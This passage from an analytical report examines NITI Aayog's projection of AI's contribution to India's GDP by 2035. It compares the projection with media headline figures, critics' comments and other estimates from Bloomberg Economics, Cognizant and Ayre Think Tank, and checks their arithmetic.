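
NITI Aayog sized the new business from the top down, by estimating global markets and the share that India might win.

These figures are revenues, so they do not supply the missing GDP figure for the third lever. Still, the lever's projected share of the growth gap, 15–20% or $255–340 billion, looks optimistic beside them. The new business would fill only 6–7% of the gap even if every dollar of its revenue counted as GDP (author's arithmetic). The lever seems to need most of the extra revenue for which NITI Aayog has not identified a source. It also overlaps somewhat with the innovation lever, because both include AI, cloud services and cybersecurity.

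The target does not fit the GDP projection either. If revenue of $750–850 billion is 7–8% of GDP, the economy would be about $10.6 trillion in 2035, well above the $8.3 trillion projected at 8% growth (author's arithmetic). The technology-services figures may be in current dollars.

NITI Aayog sees AI as both a threat and an opportunity for Indian outsourcing. It says automation is "compressing traditional service markets" and putting about 1.5 million jobs at risk, a figure in line with its jobs roadmap. Growth at large Indian IT companies has already slowed to about 3–5%, although NITI Aayog also blames economic uncertainty and growing competition. It advises companies to aim for efficiency gains of 70% or more and to charge for results instead of hours worked.

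Clients who know the work takes far less effort will probably ask to pay less. NITI Aayog still expects existing business to keep growing if companies expand in stronger fields and new countries, but it gives no revenue figure for the case where they don't. If AI lowered the price of today's work by 20%, the industry would lose $53 billion a year, about half of what the new business is supposed to bring in (author's arithmetic).

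Nasscom is more confident. In June 2026 it argued that AI would strengthen the industry by creating demand for work such as modernising old software and preparing data. But in November it asked the government for a scheme, initially for three years, to help IT companies adapt to AI, as Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) reported.

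## How was the projection received, and how does it compare with others?

From the first day, news outlets reported different headline figures for the projection, ranging from $500 billion to nearly $2 trillion. The few published critics mostly questioned who had written the report and what it left out, and said little about its arithmetic. Other estimates of AI's effect on Indian GDP range from less than 1% to about 8%, and the highest is roughly as large as the part of NITI Aayog's projection that comes from AI adoption.

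### One report, six headline figures

News reports gave different figures for the projection. On the day of the launch, Outlook Business led with $500–600 billion. Another of its stories, *NITI Aayog's 'AI for Viksit Bharat' Report Says AI could add $1Trn*, roughly doubled that. Business Today's *Niti Aayog maps India's AI moment* (2025) gave $1.1–1.4 trillion, and Entrepreneur India's *AI Could Add up to USD 1.7 Trillion to India's Economy* (2025) followed a day later. The highest figures came from IANS's *AI could add $1.9 trillion to Indian economy by 2035* and People Matters' *AI to create jobs not cut them, and boost India's GDP*, which attributed "nearly USD 2 trillion" to NITI Aayog's chief executive, B.V.R. Subrahmanyam.

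Most of these numbers match something in the report. Outlook Business explains the first two origins in the table, and the rest are inferences.

| Headline figure | Outlet | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| $500–600 billion | Outlook Business | The adoption lever alone |
| About $1 trillion | Outlook Business | The adoption and innovation levers, $780 billion–$1.075 trillion |
| $1.1–1.4 trillion | Business Today | All three levers, at 65–85% of the growth gap |
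| $1.7 trillion | Entrepreneur India | The whole growth gap |
| $1.9 trillion | IANS | The top of the range for all 18 arenas |
| Nearly $2 trillion | People Matters | The growth gap rounded up, or the same $1.9 trillion |

The first three figures are fair readings that include different levers. The $1.7 trillion is a mistake, because NITI Aayog expects other sources to fill 15–35% of the growth gap. The $1.9 trillion is harder to defend. If it comes from the 18 arenas, it includes eight industries in which NITI Aayog does not consider AI the main driver, and it leaves out the adoption lever. It is also larger than the gap itself, although the same IANS story says AI would bridge 30–35% of that gap. Subrahmanyam may have mentioned $1.9 trillion in his speech, which would explain why two outlets reported nearly the same number.

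In *AI Adoption Can Bridge $1.4 Tn Growth Gap*, Gupta (2025) wrote that AI could close almost a third of the gap and add $1.1–1.4 trillion, though a third of the $1.7 trillion gap is less than $0.6 trillion. Gupta also mentioned a $1.7 trillion opportunity and "upwards of $2–3 trillion" from India's share of global AI value.

The government's press office then repeated the error. *Transforming India with AI* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), a background paper dated 12 October, lists among its key takeaways that AI could add $1.7 trillion to India's economy by 2035. That is at least $600 billion more than the adoption and innovation levers combined (author's arithmetic).

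### What ministers and NITI Aayog's leaders said

Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman spoke mainly about regulation at the launch. "We do not want regulations that literally wipe out technology itself," she said, according to Outlook Business. She favoured sandboxes, in which companies and regulators test a technology and its rules on a small scale. Construction World's *NITI Aayog Launches AI Roadmap and Frontier Tech Repository* adds that she wanted AI adopted in every district.

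IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said AI would change every aspect of life and that India should be among the leaders in developing and using it (Sarin 2025, *AI to change the way we live and work*). He pointed to the government's 38,000 graphics processors (the chips that run AI models), which institutions across the country can use.

People Matters quotes Subrahmanyam as saying, "AI is not a job destroyer but a job enhancer." He compared today's fears about AI with the fears people had when computers were introduced, and said AI would create more jobs than it removed if India trained its workers.

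The report he was launching is more cautious. NITI Aayog writes in the closing pages that AI will displace many existing jobs, particularly clerical, routine and low-skill ones. It also cites a World Economic Forum estimate that 69 million jobs will be created and 83 million "disrupted" worldwide within five years. If "disrupted" means lost, that is a net loss of 14 million jobs, though the estimate isn't about AI alone. The GDP calculation doesn't support Subrahmanyam's claim either, because it assumes that displaced workers find new jobs.

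Under the heading "Will AI Lead to Unemployment?", the Press Information Bureau cites a Nasscom forecast that India's pool of AI professionals will grow from 600,000–650,000 to more than 1.25 million by 2027. Those extra specialists, about 600,000 of them, would not make up for the 1.5–2 million technology jobs that India could lose by 2031, according to NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap. Some of them would be existing IT workers who had retrained.

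### What critics said

The most detailed criticism came from Ruchi Gupta, who heads the Future of India Foundation, a policy organisation. In an article on the AI Spectrum India website, she compared the report with NITI Aayog's 2018 AI strategy, which covered what AI could do for health, farming and education. She called the 2025 report "very industry-focused" and blamed an expert council "dominated by industry".

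The membership list supports her claim. Five of the ten members come from companies or an industry body, two from McKinsey and one from a law firm. The other two are a current and a former NITI Aayog official. The list includes nobody from a university, a trade union or a consumer group. The outside specialists whom NITI Aayog thanks come from the biotechnology industry and the central bank.

The adoption lever depends most on its assumption about what happens to workers after automation, which a council like this could easily overlook. Ruchi Gupta also raised this concern, arguing that NITI Aayog recommends Singapore's method of mapping how jobs in each industry will change but should have worked out how to apply it to India, with "a surplus workforce and far less formalisation". AI Spectrum India cites an IMF estimate that generative AI could affect over a quarter of Indian workers, and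 that 12% of the workforce are at high risk of losing their jobs to it. The adoption lever implies that AI and robots will take over a similar share of work, although the two measures differ.

AI Spectrum India also asked whether McKinsey's involvement had tilted the report towards business priorities, and pointed out that the Cabinet had not approved it. Ruchi Gupta wants a national AI policy that the Cabinet endorses. Her foundation found that fewer than 1% of parliamentary questions between June 2019 and April 2025 were about AI.

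The lack of Cabinet approval does not affect whether NITI Aayog's calculations are right. But the projected $500–600 billion depends on fast AI adoption, and NITI Aayog cannot fund the measures meant to speed adoption or order anyone to carry them out.

In December 2025 the *Financial Express* published a second critique, *Gauging AI impact on growth, job losses*. Padaki and Roychoudhury (2025) called the projection and the jobs roadmap a starting framework that overlooked AI's potential as digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems that any company can build on, such as India's UPI payments network. NITI Aayog does suggest linking AI to UPI and funding shared data and computing for banks as public goods, but it doesn't estimate the value of either. A large programme of this kind could therefore add something that the projection leaves out.

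Padaki and Roychoudhury describe the $500–600 billion as gains in manufacturing and banking, and the $280–475 billion as gains in drugs and cars. Both descriptions are too narrow. Manufacturing and banking account for only about a quarter of the first figure, the adoption lever, and the second, the innovation lever, covers ten industries. The mix-up is understandable because NITI Aayog discusses only those four industries in detail.

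Experts gave the numbers little scrutiny. Gupta's long article for the broadcaster ETV Bharat quotes four outside specialists, all of them in cybercrime, cybersecurity or cyber law and none an economist. They warned about fraud, deepfakes and dependence on imported technology, and one repeated the $1.7 trillion figure.

### The $170 billion estimate

In October 2026, Jagran's *Free Trade Agreements और AI भारत के नए ग्रोथ इंजन* (2026), a Hindi news story, gave a much smaller figure in its headline, which said that trade agreements and AI would add $170 billion to GDP by 2035. If that were right, the two together would add less than a third of the gain projected from the adoption lever.

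The headline, based on a Bloomberg Economics report of 12 October 2026, merged two separate findings. The $170 billion is the effect of trade agreements alone, as Business Standard's *FTAs can add $170 billion to India's GDP by 2035* (2026) shows. Bloomberg Economics estimated that the agreements already in force would raise 2035 GDP by 1.2%. Deals with the European Union and New Zealand would bring the gain to 1.7%, or about $140 billion in constant 2025 dollars. Further agreements, including one with the United States, would bring it to 2.1%, or $170 billion.

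Bloomberg Economics estimated AI's effect on India's GDP growth rate instead of giving a dollar amount. According to IANS's *India emerging as 'major pole' amid capital shifts, AI evolution* (2026), AI could raise growth by up to 0.9 percentage points a year, although poor infrastructure may limit the gain.

If the $170 billion gain from trade deals is 2.1% of GDP, Bloomberg Economics expects an economy of about $8.1 trillion in 2035 before that gain (author's arithmetic). That is close to the $8.3 trillion that NITI Aayog projects at 8% growth, and far above the $6.6 trillion it projects at its business-as-usual rate of 5.7%. Bloomberg Economics may have included some benefit from AI in its baseline, but the comparison is further evidence that 5.7% is too low.

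### How the estimates compare

Tom Orlik, Bloomberg Economics' chief economist, explained the AI estimate in Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026). His team looks at which tasks in each job AI could support. It expects large effects in professional services and small ones, for now, in farming. The 0.9-point estimate applies if AI mainly makes people more productive in the jobs they already have. If AI replaces workers, productivity may still rise, but the gains would go mostly to business owners and early investors. Orlik said nobody yet knows which will happen. He expects productivity gains to take three to five years.

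Cognizant, an IT services company, published a lower estimate in November 2026. *AI adoption could add up to $84 billion annually to India's GDP* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the company surveyed 700 employees and 75 senior executives in ten industries. Almost all the employees in India said AI had made them more productive, by 15% on average. Cognizant estimated that AI could add $28–84 billion to annual GDP under realistic adoption. It also gave a theoretical ceiling of $830 billion, assuming the entire workforce uses AI and every productivity gain becomes output, but said this was not a forecast.

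Two days later, a study of Commonwealth countries by Ayre Think Tank put the gain for India at $79.1 billion after ten years. IANS's *AI could add $79 billion to India's economy in a decade* (2026) gives a range of $39.6–118.7 billion but does not explain the method. The low and high figures are half and 1.5 times the central one, so Ayre probably scaled a single estimate up and down. All three would fit an assumption that AI adds 1%, 2% or 3% to an economy of about $3.96 trillion, roughly India's present size. This is a guess, but if it is right, the study is of little use as an independent check.

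The author calculated the last two columns of the table using NITI Aayog's baseline of $6.6 trillion in 2035, except for Cognizant's figures. Those have no stated target year and are shown as a share of a $3.6 trillion economy.

| Estimate | Target year | Published gain | Share of GDP | Points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NITI Aayog, adoption lever | 2035 | $500–600 billion | 7.5–9% | 0.7–0.8 |
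| NITI Aayog, adoption and innovation | 2035 | $780 billion–$1.075 trillion | 12–16% | 1.0–1.4 |
| Bloomberg Economics | None stated | Up to 0.9 points a year | Up to 8%, if the boost lasts from 2026 to 2035 | Up to 0.9 |
| Cognizant, realistic scenarios | None stated | $28–84 billion | 0.8–2.3% | Not comparable |
| Ayre Think Tank | About 2036 | $39.6–118.7 billion | 0.6–1.8% | 0.1–0.2 |

Bloomberg Economics comes closest to supporting NITI Aayog's projection. The upper limit of its estimate is slightly above the yearly effect of the adoption lever, but below that of the two levers together. The gain by 2035 depends heavily on timing. If the full 0.9 points began only in 2030, in line with Orlik's three to five years, it would be about 4% of GDP, or $290 billion (author's arithmetic).

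### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about how much of the gain in productivity becomes higher output. NITI Aayog assumes that nearly all of it does, because displaced workers will produce something else. Bloomberg Economics reaches its upper limit only if people keep their jobs. Cognizant's realistic scenarios are 3–10% of its theoretical ceiling, so the company expects most of the potential to go unused.

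Cognizant's survey gives some reason for that caution. Dhruvaraj reports that 35% of business leaders saw better workforce productivity, but 84% had seen no reduction in costs and 91% had seen no effect on revenue. More than a third had paused or stopped AI projects because the returns were unclear. The sample of 75 executives is small, and results from 2026 can't show what will happen by 2035. But Cognizant earns money by helping companies adopt technology, so it has no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

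Estimates of AI adoption also vary widely with what is counted. The Press Information Bureau cites a Nasscom finding that 87% of Indian enterprises actively use AI, while the leaders in Cognizant's survey estimated that only 36% of employees had access to AI tools. Both can be true, because a company counts as a user even if most of its staff never use AI. The share of work that AI does matters more for GDP than the share of companies that use it.

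The estimates cover different technologies and industries, too. NITI Aayog includes industrial robots and 16 sectors, while Cognizant asked office-based and other enterprise employees about AI tools. The brokerage Equirus looked only at software such as language models and coding assistants. Finance, IT and professional services are the most exposed to this software and produce about 23% of India's output, according to IANS's *AI-driven adoption to support India's GDP growth through services sector* (2026). If all of the adoption lever's gain came from these industries, AI would have to make them 33–39% larger in 2035 than they would otherwise be (author's arithmetic). NITI Aayog's total therefore depends on AI and robots spreading well beyond office work.

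### What became of the projection

The Government of India's *Economic Survey 2025-26*, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy, was published in early 2026 and was more wary than the speeches at the launch. It treats AI as a strategic choice and opens its AI chapter with "What we know, and what we still don't". It warns that "unchecked replacement of the workforce by automation has destabilising effects", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Economic Survey 2025-26 Proposes Creation of AI Economic Council*. The proposed AI Economic Council would work with companies on a ten-year plan for introducing AI, including which jobs it would affect and where. NITI Aayog's projection would be more reliable if it used such information.

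The survey also puts India's medium-term growth potential at 7%, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Economic Survey 2025-26*. Finance ministry economists thus expect growth well above the 5.7% baseline in NITI Aayog's report, which the finance minister launched. At 7%, the growth gap would be about half as large as NITI Aayog says.

The government has acted on training, one of the conditions Subrahmanyam set for AI to create jobs. In August 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a plan to teach AI skills to ten million young people within a year, the founder of Ayre Think Tank told IANS. Ten million people is about 2% of the labour force (author's arithmetic).

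NITI Aayog promised to revise the projection periodically, but the online text still carries the original figures for the adoption lever. The two leaders who presented it have been replaced, and by November 2026 Ashok Lahiri was vice chairman and Anurag Jain chief executive. At a workshop that month, Lahiri spoke of building a $30–40 trillion economy by 2047. IANS's report on the event, *NITI Aayog unveils roadmap for $30-40 trillion economy by 2047* (2026), does not mention the AI projection, but this means little because the workshop was about public leadership. To reach Lahiri's target from $3.6 trillion in 2024, GDP would have to grow 10–11% a year (author's arithmetic). The target probably includes inflation, which makes it hard to compare with the 8% path.
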